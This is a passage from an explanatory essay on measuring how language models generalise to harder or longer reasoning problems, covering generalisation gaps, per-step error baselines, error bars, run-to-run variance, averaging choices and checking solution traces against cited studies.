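Real grids often look different. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) uses puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out which characters lie. GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on 10,000 eight-character puzzles, scored about 90 per cent on puzzles with four or five characters. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes five models, each trained on one of five difficulty levels. The models trained on the hardest levels also solved easy problems.

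Neither result is evidence of extrapolation, because the test problems were easier than the training problems. Only the cells where the test level is harder than the training level measure extrapolation. An average over a whole row, such as a score on a test with equal numbers of questions from every level, combines results on problems easier and harder than the training problems.

### When the generalisation gap misleads

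The generalisation gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy. It can stay almost the same while a model improves a lot, and it is zero for a model that guesses at every level. Before training, LLaMA averaged 64 per cent on the ID levels and 8 per cent on the OOD levels, a gap of 55 points. After training it averaged 96 and 44 per cent, a gap of 53 points, even though it solved five times as many of the longer, OOD problems.

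The gap also misleads when the ID and OOD sets contain different mixes of tasks, as in the averages Saxton and colleagues reported. Averaging the per-task gaps over only the tasks that appear in both sets avoids this.

Comparing a model with others that have similar ID accuracy also helps. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy along a nearly straight line across many models and datasets. Where such a line exists, a model above it generalises unusually well. Algorithmic tasks need not produce such a line, and the recursive models of Shakhvalieva and colleagues had very different OOD scores at similar ID accuracy.

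### What occasional slips predict

A model that follows the right procedure may still make occasional mistakes. If each step succeeds independently with probability s, accuracy on k steps is s^k, as in the earlier word-problem calculation. With s = 0.99, this is 0.86 for 15 steps and 0.79 for 23. A model trained on up to 15 steps could therefore lose 7 points by 23 steps while still following the right procedure.

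The same formula gives the length at which accuracy falls to one half:

k = ln 0.5 / ln s.

That is 69 steps for s = 0.99 and 138 for s = 0.995. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to show how small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. The relation assumes that the success rate is the same at every step and that the model never corrects a mistake.

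To use it as a baseline, a researcher estimates s from the trained levels and predicts the harder ones. If c_k of the n_k questions at level k were answered correctly, the best estimate is the s that maximises

Σ [c_k ln(s^k) + (n_k − c_k) ln(1 − s^k)],

where the sum runs over the trained levels. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, fit s in this way, but to every length they tested. That describes the whole curve, whereas a test of generalisation should leave the harder levels out of the fit.

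In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on iGSM word problems with up to 15 operations, then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several levels. It answered 98.8 per cent correctly at 15 operations. Fitting s to that level alone gives s = 0.988^(1/15), or about 0.9992.

| Operations | Predicted | Observed |
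|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% (fitted) | 98.8% |
| 20 | 98.4% | 83.3% |
| 21 | 98.3% | 77.8% |
| 22 | 98.2% | 67.8% |
| 23 | 98.2% | 58.0% |

An accuracy of 58 per cent at 23 operations would require an error rate of about 2.3 per cent per operation, nearly thirty times the fitted rate. Occasional slips cannot explain that, so the model's procedure probably breaks down on longer problems.

At the fitted rate, the model should have made about 17 errors on the 4,028 test problems with up to 13 operations, but it made none. Its error rate was therefore already rising within the trained levels.

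Lucky answers can distort the fit. In one task from Chapra and colleagues, the model tracks alliances and rivalries among ten characters. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), the fitted s of 0.863 predicts 48 per cent accuracy at five steps and 23 per cent at ten, but the observed scores were 35 and 5 per cent. The model also got 2 of 40 questions right at 50 steps, which is almost impossible at s = 0.863. Such results pull the estimate up. Fitting only the levels where accuracy is well above the guessing rate avoids this.

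### Steps that affect one another

Errors are not independent. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models made an error on 3.1 per cent of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9 per cent of steps that followed a wrong one. This kind of dependence does not imply that accuracy must fall faster than s^k, contrary to what Chapra and colleagues conclude, because further errors cannot make a problem that already contains one more wrong.

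Errors that cluster in the same problems can raise accuracy. If two steps each fail 10 per cent of the time, 81 per cent of problems are free of errors when the failures are independent, and 90 per cent when both steps always fail together. For accuracy to fall faster than s^k, the error rate has to rise in problems with no errors so far.

Sinha and colleagues found such a rise even in a task that required no planning. The model received a list of words with a number for each. On each turn, it was given one of the words and had to add that word's number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of this group, Qwen3 32B, completed fewer than half of its runs correctly by turn 15.

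They then replaced the earlier answers with correct ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. It was still below its starting value, so longer text alone lowered accuracy somewhat, though much less for the largest models. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy further, except in models trained to reason at length before answering.

A fall below the s^k prediction can therefore come from a failing method or from a longer text to keep track of. Supplying the correct earlier steps and asking only for the next one can help separate these causes. *Omanic* (2026) does this for questions that need four linked answers. Models got 33.0 per cent of fourth answers wrong when they relied on their own earlier answers and 28.3 per cent wrong when they were given correct ones, so most of the errors came from the fourth step itself.

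Self-correction can raise accuracy above the baseline. In a 2024 follow-up to their iGSM study, Ye and colleagues inserted wrong steps into the training solutions, each immediately followed by its correction. Models trained this way solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. Even when about half of the steps in the training solutions had an error inserted, the models rarely made mistakes and corrected the ones they made.

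If a model repairs a share r of its errors, its effective success rate per step becomes

1 − (1 − s)(1 − r).

With s = 0.99 and r = 0.5, the success rate per step is 0.995, and accuracy at 23 steps is 89 per cent, compared with 79 per cent without repair. The curve keeps its shape, so the fitted s reflects both how often the model makes errors and how often it repairs them. If a model repairs a smaller share of its errors on long problems, accuracy will fall below the prediction even if each first attempt is as reliable as before.

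### How many questions and how many runs

A score based on n independent questions has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy. For 250 questions at 80 per cent accuracy, that is about 2.5 points, so the true accuracy probably lies between 75 and 85 per cent. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends printing the standard error in brackets beside each score, along with the number of questions.

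The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If a test has 250 questions but only 50 templates, a model that fails one question may well fail the others with the same template. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, standard errors that account for such groups were more than three times as large as the formula's on some tests. Generating one question per template, where the task allows it, removes the problem.

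The formula also fails for scores near 0 or 100 per cent when the test has few questions. For a model that gets 20 out of 20 right, the standard error comes out as zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this kind of error bar for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives a range of 84 to 100 per cent for the same result.

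These error bars don't include the variation between training runs. Puduppully and colleagues trained a second model with the same recipe, and it scored 47.3 per cent at 23 operations, compared with 58.0 for the first. With 4,096 questions, each score has a standard error of 0.8 points, so the difference came from training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of one recipe differed by up to 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change the study tested.

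Adding more questions does not reduce this variation. Suppose runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each run answers 250 new questions at 80 per cent accuracy. The table shows the standard error of the average score.

| Training runs | Questions per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 5.6 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.2 points |
| 5 | 250 | 2.5 points |

The number of runs also limits the statistical significance a comparison can reach. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that with three runs per method, an exact rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.10, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. The minimum is 0.03 with four runs per method and 0.008 with five. Five runs per method and at least 250 questions per level are a reasonable starting point for comparing training methods. If researchers cannot retrain a model, they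 can change only the number of questions, and the result applies to that model rather than to its training method.

### Ways of averaging

When a single number is unavoidable, the choice of mean decides which improvements count. The table compares three means of two scores.

| Scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
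| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A gain of 0.1 at either level raises the arithmetic mean by the same amount. This mean is the share of questions a model would solve if both levels were equally common, so it is the natural choice for expected accuracy. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, rises equally for equal percentage gains, so improving a score from 0.1 to 0.2 raises it far more than improving one from 0.9 to 1.0. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, recommends choosing between these two means by whether absolute or relative changes matter. Of the three means, a weak score lowers the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, the most.

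A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated video, therefore replaces scores near zero with a small minimum value. The result then depends on the minimum chosen, and at hard levels it also depends heavily on chance. If a model scores 0.9 at an easy level and gets one of 250 questions right at a hard level, its geometric mean is 0.06. If it gets two right, the mean is 0.08.

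An overall score also depends on how it weights the ID and OOD tests. For its main experiment on school word problems, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* reports the geometric mean of one ID test and five OOD tests, so the OOD tests have five-sixths of the weight. A model trained to solve problems by writing programs came first overall, at 46.2, although its ID accuracy of 62.8 per cent was below that of several others.

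The choice of mean may affect rankings less than scores. *ATLAS* (2026), which tests models on long texts, compared these means on 26 models, and no model moved more than three places when either of the others replaced the harmonic mean. But a model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 gets 70.0 with the arithmetic mean and 54.0 with the harmonic, so scores from papers that use different means are not comparable.

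### Scoring the working as well as the answer

A model can get the right answer without following the procedure. The iGSM generator records which quantities each step depends on, so Puduppully and colleagues could use a program to check a model's written solution, or trace. A trace is valid if every name it uses is already defined, every step uses the inputs the problem specifies, the arithmetic is correct and the last step defines the quantity asked for. Their model was trained only on valid traces.

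| Operations | Correct answer with a valid trace | Correct answers whose trace is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.3% of problems | 0.5% |
| 20 | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 68.1% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 53.2% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 39.7% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, the model answered 2,376 of the 4,096 problems correctly, but 750 of those answers had an invalid trace. Accuracy falls by 41 percentage points between 15 and 23 operations when only the answer must be correct, and by 59 when the trace must also be valid.

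Nearly half of the 750 invalid traces had visible faults, such as a symbol that the model never defined. The other 384 failed only when compared with the problem. In most of these, a step used a wrong quantity that happened to have the right value or to give the right result. In one problem, the number for a stork's thalamus is 7 more than the number for an owl's organs. The model added 7 to the number for the owl's cells instead, which gave the right result because both of the owl's numbers were 0. In another 119 traces, the model used a wrong value but later multiplied it by zero.

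None of the 750 traces contained an arithmetic error, partly because such an error would usually have made the answer wrong as well. The check compares the inputs of each step but not how the step combines them, so 109 solutions at this level passed and still reached a wrong answer.

Ye and colleagues count a solution as correct only if its whole trace is valid, and they reported about 77 per cent accuracy at 23 operations. Puduppully and colleagues used the same recipe and criterion but got 39.7 per cent, or 41.3 per cent with twice as much training. Their ID scores were within a point of the original scores, so the results on longer problems were much harder to reproduce.

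A model can have a high ID average even when its traces are worthless. Puduppully and colleagues also paired every training problem with the solution to a different problem. The resulting model never wrote a valid trace but still answered 82 per cent of ID problems correctly, because most were short enough to solve without any working. On problems with 15 operations it scored 20 per cent, not far above the roughly 15 per cent it would get by always answering 0.

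A model may compute an answer properly without writing the steps down, so an invalid trace does not prove that it failed to do so. But the written solution is then not evidence that the model followed the procedure. In tests by Chapra and colleagues, 14.5 per cent of correct answers came after working that had already departed from the correct steps, and the share was highest on their hardest task.

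Checking steps requires a generator that stores them and a checker that accepts every sound method. For the sequence 2, 5, 14, 41, one solver may find q = −1 and compute 3 × 41 − 1, while another may triple the last difference and compute 41 + 3 × 27. Both get 122, and both methods work at every level once p is known, but a checker that requires q would wrongly reject the second.

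## What random held-out tests miss

A random held-out test draws its questions from the training region, so it can reveal only the mistakes a model makes there. If the model's rule is wrong on a fraction e of the region, a test of n questions misses the fault entirely with probability (1 − e)^n. A test of 250 questions has a 78 per cent chance of missing a fault that affects one question in a thousand, though a much larger test would probably find it. But if the rule is right throughout the region, e is zero, and no test drawn from that region can reveal whether the rule fails elsewhere.

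### Many rules fit the same training data

Training on all three levels of the sequence generator rules out the shortcut of repeating the last step, but it leaves many other wrong rules. The intended procedure multiplies the last step by r, the ratio of the last two steps, and adds the result to the last term. Now replace the multiplier r with

g(r) = r + c × (r − 1)(r − 2)(r − 3),

where c can be any number. The extra part is zero when r is 1, 2 or 3, so every choice of c gives the right answer for all 500 sequences that the generator can produce. (In a constant sequence the last step is zero, so the multiplier makes no difference.) The rules disagree only outside the training region, as with 2, 7, 27, 107, where r = 4.

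| c | Accuracy on all 500 sequences | Answer to 2, 7, 27, 107 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 427 (correct) |
| −1/6 | 100% | 347 |
| −1/2 | 100% | 187 |
| 1 | 100% | 907 |

The rule with c = −1/6 treats a ratio of 4 as if it were 3, as a model might if it had learned three separate cases and used the nearest one. No split of the 500 sequences would expose this error, because the rule is correct on all of them.

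### Which rule training picks

Since many rules fit, the outcome depends on which of them training tends to find. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, study this for functions whose inputs are all +1 or −1. One of their examples is a majority vote among three people, with +1 for yes and −1 for no:

majority = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2.

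Suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in the training data. Then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is zero for every training example, and adding any multiple of it to the formula leaves the fit perfect. Abbe and colleagues prove that three simple types of network settle on the version with the least weight on products of many inputs. Their experiments with encoder-only transformers, which read the whole input at once, show the same tendency. In this example, adding x₃/2 times the zero term cancels the three-way product and gives

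(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2.

| Votes | In training? | True majority | Learned formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| Yes, no, no | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| No, no, yes | Never | −1 | +1 |
| No, no, no | Never | −1 | −3 |

Under the learned formula, voter 3 can overrule the other two. The formula is right on all six combinations of votes that occur in training, so it would score perfectly on a random held-out test drawn from those same combinations. The tendency to favor smaller products is not universal. Very large learning rates and some other network designs leave more weight on the larger products, and the tendency can fade when the target depends on many inputs or when a transformer reads strictly from left to right.

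*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the function preferred under this tendency ignores every position that training left unused. The proof treats a short string as a long one whose unused positions all hold +1. If a function fits the short strings but also uses a later position, replacing that position with +1 gives a function that still fits every training example and has less weight on large products. On parity, a model with this tendency trained on 20 positions would report the parity of the first 20 bits of a 40-bit string, which is right half the time.

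In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) propose that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the training data. This rival account predicts success as well as failure. They measure length in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. Counting from 2 to 5, for example, has a short program that works at any length, which is to add one to the latest number and stop at 5. Models trained on counts of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect at 100, and those trained on counts of up to 60 or more stayed almost perfect up to 150, the longest length tested. They also describe a simple case in which their account predicts the right behaviour and a preference for small products predicts the wrong one.

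One of their conditions for success is that no program shorter than the correct one fits the training data but fails outside the training region. Training the sequence model on p = 1 alone violates this condition, because repeating the last step is simpler than recovering p and q.

### Near-perfect ID scores cannot choose a model

Researchers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on held-out questions from the training region. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) reports that this procedure fails on the CLRS benchmark, the predecessor of CLRS-Text. CLRS tasks present the inputs of textbook algorithms as graphs, which are sets of nodes connected by edges. For each task, the networks trained on 100,000 graphs of 16 nodes. The ID test used new graphs of the same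 size, and the OOD test used graphs of 64 nodes.

Three tasks show the problem. Two of them are finding articulation points and finding bridges, which are the nodes and edges whose removal would split a connected graph. The third, matrix chain order, is finding the order of multiplying a row of matrices that takes the fewest scalar multiplications.

| Task | What differed between versions | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
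|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation points | Network design | 100% | 69% to 88% |
| Bridges | Amount of training | Almost perfect | About 30%, rising above 90% |
| Matrix chain order | Training run | 99.5% | About 60% or about 80% |

Stopping training on the bridges task as soon as the ID score levelled off would have left a model with an OOD accuracy of about 30 per cent. For matrix chain order, Mahdavi and colleagues also blended the weights of two trained models in varying proportions, and over part of the range, ID accuracy rose while OOD accuracy fell.

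Equal ID scores can also hide opposite weaknesses. In another experiment, Mahdavi and colleagues built graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours. One split increased the number of nodes from 16 to 32 and kept four neighbours per node. The other kept 32 nodes and increased the neighbours per node from four to eight. The table shows results for depth-first search, which follows one path as far as possible before backing up, and for Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest set of edges connecting all the nodes.

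| Algorithm | What grew | ID, per node | OOD, per node | OOD, whole graph right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | Nodes | 100.0% | 81.8% | 3.7% |
| Depth-first search | Neighbours | 99.6% | 98.9% | 81.6% |
| Prim | Nodes | 98.4% | 95.3% | 53.2% |
| Prim | Neighbours | 97.4% | 85.7% | 4.5% |

The depth-first search model mostly handled extra neighbours but not larger graphs. The Prim model had more trouble with extra neighbours. All four in-distribution scores are between 97 and 100 per cent.

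An OOD test can miss the same failures as an ID test if its generator rarely produces difficult cases. The best model for finding bridges scored 98 per cent on the larger graphs, in which nearly all bridges lay on chains hanging off the main part of the graph. Mahdavi and colleagues then built 1,000 pairs of graphs, each with two dense clusters. In one graph, a single edge joined the clusters and was therefore a bridge, while in the other, a second edge also joined them, so the first was not a bridge. The model judged both graphs correctly in seven pairs, or 0.7 per cent, while random guessing would score 25 per cent.

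### Addition that extends in some runs

The most striking example of variation between runs is the addition of long numbers. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits and tested them on 1,000 sums at each length up to 100. They wrote each number with the units digit first and put a letter before each digit to mark its place, so that the model could find the two digits to add. They also changed the position encoding, which marks where each symbol stands, so that training covered a wider range of positions.

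Ten training runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All were perfect on the trained lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. The best run scored more than 98 per cent on sums of 100 digits, 2.5 times the trained length, while two runs in the error analysis scored close to zero at 100 digits. A second experiment combined three sets of starting weights with five orderings of the data. Accuracy on long sums also varied with the ordering, although some starting weights gave good results with almost any order.

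The best of ten runs shows what a recipe can achieve, but not how well it usually does. If a recipe worked in one run out of five, the chance of at least one success in ten runs would be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. Someone who trained a single model with that recipe would probably get a failure and could not detect it from the ID score.

The distance that a model can extend also depends on where the training stops.

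| Longest training sums | Accuracy holds up to about | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 1.0 |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 1.25 |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 1.5 |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 2.5 |

With a cut-off of 10 digits, this design would have seemed unable to extend addition to longer numbers at all. Making the model larger did not reliably help. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80 per cent on sums of 100 digits, beating one with 268 million.

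### Four faults behind one low score

A low OOD score can have several causes, and one can mask another. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) separates these causes in transformers with one or two layers. The basic training set contains all 10,000 sums of two integers from 0 to 99, written in a fixed layout such as 49+07=056.

Column addition needs only 200 facts, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. Shintani wrote a simple program that collects these facts from the training sums and uses them to answer the test sums. A second version can also swap the two digits, so it can get 3 + 8 from 8 + 3. The table shows how the two versions do on different splits of the two-digit sums.

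| Left out of training | Facts only | Facts with swapping |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of the sums | 100% | 100% |
| Certain pairs of units digits | 0% | 85% |
| Certain tens digits with a carry | 0% | 70% |
| Sums with sustained carrying | 0% | 0% |

A model needs only the 200 facts to pass the random test, and the 80 per cent of sums used for training contain all of them. It could pass and still be unable to handle a third column. When Shintani tested the trained networks on three-digit numbers, they failed for four reasons, and each one after the first became visible only when extra training data had weakened the one before.

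1. **Layout.** A one-layer model got 92 per cent of two-digit sums right but only 0.08 per cent when the same sums appeared as, for example, 049+007=0056. Adding the new layout to the training data raised this to 44 per cent, although the model had then trained on these very questions.
2. **Carrying.** The model treated the hundreds digit as a sign that the tens had carried. In every two-digit sum the two are identical, because no total exceeds 198. In 201 + 760 = 961 they differ, since the hundreds digit is 9 and the tens do not carry. Examples aimed at this confusion corrected the preference, while the same amount of duplicated data did not.
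3. **Joining the digits.** After the second repair, the model got the two highest digits right in 69 per cent of three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds, up from almost none. It got the whole answer right in only 3 per cent. Starting from a model with better carrying, examples that paired the right upper digits with the right lower ones raised whole-answer accuracy from between 31 and 42 per cent to between 54 and 70, depending on the type of sum.
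4. **The tens digit.** In a two-layer model, at least 95 per cent of the remaining errors with correct upper digits were in the tens digit alone. It was usually too low when the tens did not carry and too high when they did. Training on this fault raised accuracy on sums that carry into the thousands from 66.4 to 82.2 per cent, averaged over ten runs.

The second fault is another case where two rules agree throughout the training region. A single score on three-digit sums would have stayed near zero through the first two repairs, even though the second corrected most of the upper digits. The models are tiny, so the faults may not appear in the same order in larger ones.

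### Judging training methods

An OOD split can also change the conclusion about a training method. Many researchers use a curriculum, training on easy problems first and harder ones later. Mordig and colleagues compared this with random order and three other schedules, with the number of training steps fixed. The table shows average accuracy on word problems with 6 to 18 steps after reinforcement learning on problems with one to five steps.

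| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 8% | 44% | 45% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 51% | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 30% | 42% | 44% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 77% | 82% | 83% |

The order of the training problems made at most a 2-point difference, far less than training itself. The other schedules, including one that started with the hardest problems, gave similar results. Results were also similar on two other tasks, adding up many quantities and working out which characters always lie.

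It mattered more whether the model was trained with reinforcement learning or with supervised fine-tuning, in which it copies worked solutions. Reinforcement learning generally improved accuracy on harder problems when the model already had some ability. On two of the three tasks, supervised fine-tuning sometimes left models worse on harder problems than before training. The experiment covered only fixed schedules and models of up to 9 billion parameters, so a curriculum that adapts to the model's progress could still help.

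Mordig and colleagues started from pretrained models, whose earlier training data is unknown. Zhang, Neubig and Yue controlled every stage of training (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, 2025). They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on generated word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems from one of four ranges. They scored each model on a single attempt and on whether at least one of 128 attempts succeeded, and counted a solution only if all its steps were right.

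On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning made the first attempt more reliable but never raised the 128-attempt score. On longer problems, training with 11 to 14 operations, a length the model could previously solve only occasionally, raised both. Training on much longer problems helped less, presumably because the model rarely earned a reward. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why some researchers found that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities, having tested mostly on familiar kinds of problem, while others who tested mostly on unfamiliar kinds found new abilities.

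For a model trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, only the problems with 15 to 20 test extrapolation. On these, mid-training (next-word training on problems with 11 to 14 operations) followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by up to 10.8 per cent with the same total compute. Giving reinforcement learning a small share of the compute produced the best single-attempt results on 11 to 14 operations, but a larger share worked better on 15 to 20.

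Zhang and colleagues also changed the setting of the story, for example from a zoo to a school. During pretraining, the models saw long problems in one setting but only two-operation problems in the other. They then received reinforcement learning on equal shares of both settings. When the second setting made up none or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not teach the models to solve problems in that setting. When it made up 1 per cent, they learned to solve even 20-operation problems there. A test on the first setting would not have revealed this difference.

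The experiments so far use generated problems, but the pattern also appears in ordinary benchmarks. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, sorted the questions of six benchmarks by difficulty, using the published answers of thousands of language models. In their statistical model, a language model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

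1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

The probability of a correct answer is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty, and 73 per cent when ability is one unit higher. Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten equal groups, trained a model on one group with supervised fine-tuning, and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

The gains were largest on groups close in difficulty to the training group and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, sometimes until the model did worse than before training. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest group got worse at easy questions, which a random held-out test from the training group could not have revealed.

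The groups are small, however. GSM8K, a set of word problems, has about 132 questions per group, which leaves little training data and makes individual results noisy, with a standard error of more than 4 points at 50 per cent accuracy. The difficulty scores also differ from a generator's levels. Their correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems, so training on questions that are easy for models is not the same as training on short problems.

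### Is a wrong answer outside the training region an error?

If every value of c in g(r) fits the training data, those data do not establish that 427 is the right continuation of 2, 7, 27, 107. An answer of 347 is also consistent with them. Abbe and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that on the unseen part "all bets are off". Mahdavi and colleagues give an example from graph search. On a tree, a connected graph without loops, breadth-first and depth-first search give the same output because every node points back to its parent, so training only on trees does not determine which of the two algorithms a model should learn.

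Zhou, Alon and colleagues showed the same thing experimentally with addition. Of the models they trained on identical data, some could add 100-digit numbers and others could not, so the data alone cannot have determined which ones succeeded.

The objection fails when something other than the training examples determines the answer and the model has had a chance to learn it. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, each question includes code that determines the answer for any model that understands Python. Similarly, a pretrained model has often seen "twice as many" in text, so it should interpret the phrase the same way in a ten-step problem as in a five-step one.

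Stating the rule does not always help a model trained from scratch. If every training question begins "Each term is p times the previous one plus q", the model can learn to ignore that sentence because it never changes, and repeating it in a test question at p = 4 adds no information. If each question instead gives its own rule, such as "multiply by 3, then subtract 1", ignoring the numbers leads to mistakes in training, which pushes the model to use them. The model still has to extend what it learned to a multiplier of 4.

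Addition lies in between. The sum of two 100-digit numbers has one correct value, so anyone who wants a model that adds can fairly count a wrong total as an error. But a model trained from scratch on shorter sums can learn only from those examples. Its failure shows that it learned a function other than addition, not that it misapplied a rule it knew.

The objection holds fully for a sequence model trained only on first-order rules and then tested on a second-order rule that the question does not state. It also holds for the three voters, if the model has no information about the vote beyond the training data. A test can still show which rule a given design and training method favour, which helps someone choose between methods. In these cases, the researcher should report how often the model's answers match the intended rule instead of calling every other answer a reasoning failure.

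A researcher can check which situation applies by trying to write a second rule that fits the training data, the wording of the question and the ordinary meaning of the task. If that rule is as simple as the intended one but gives a different answer, the test measures a preference between rules. The rules with c other than 0 fit the sequences but are more complicated than the intended rule, so a solver who prefers simple rules would still answer 427. Asking a model to do the same is reasonable if the question states the form of the rule.

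### When a random held-out test is the right one

A random held-out test is the best choice for measuring performance in the training region, provided that it contains no training questions. It can show whether a model has memorised individual questions, and it gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy on future questions from the same generator settings. If a program will only send a model sequences with p from 1 to 3, all the rules in the table for c are equally good, and testing p = 4 would reject some of them for errors that no user will encounter.

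A random test is also the right choice when the training region covers every case that matters. A researcher who needs only sums of numbers below 100 can train on a random 80 per cent of the 10,000 possible sums and test on the rest. Learning the 200 column facts is then enough, and it doesn't matter how the model would handle a third column.

Even when measuring extrapolation, researchers should run the random test first, to confirm that the model has learned the trained levels. While ID scores are well below 100 per cent, they can also help detect overfitting or a fault in the training code. Once several versions of the model score close to 100 per cent, researchers need another test to choose between them.
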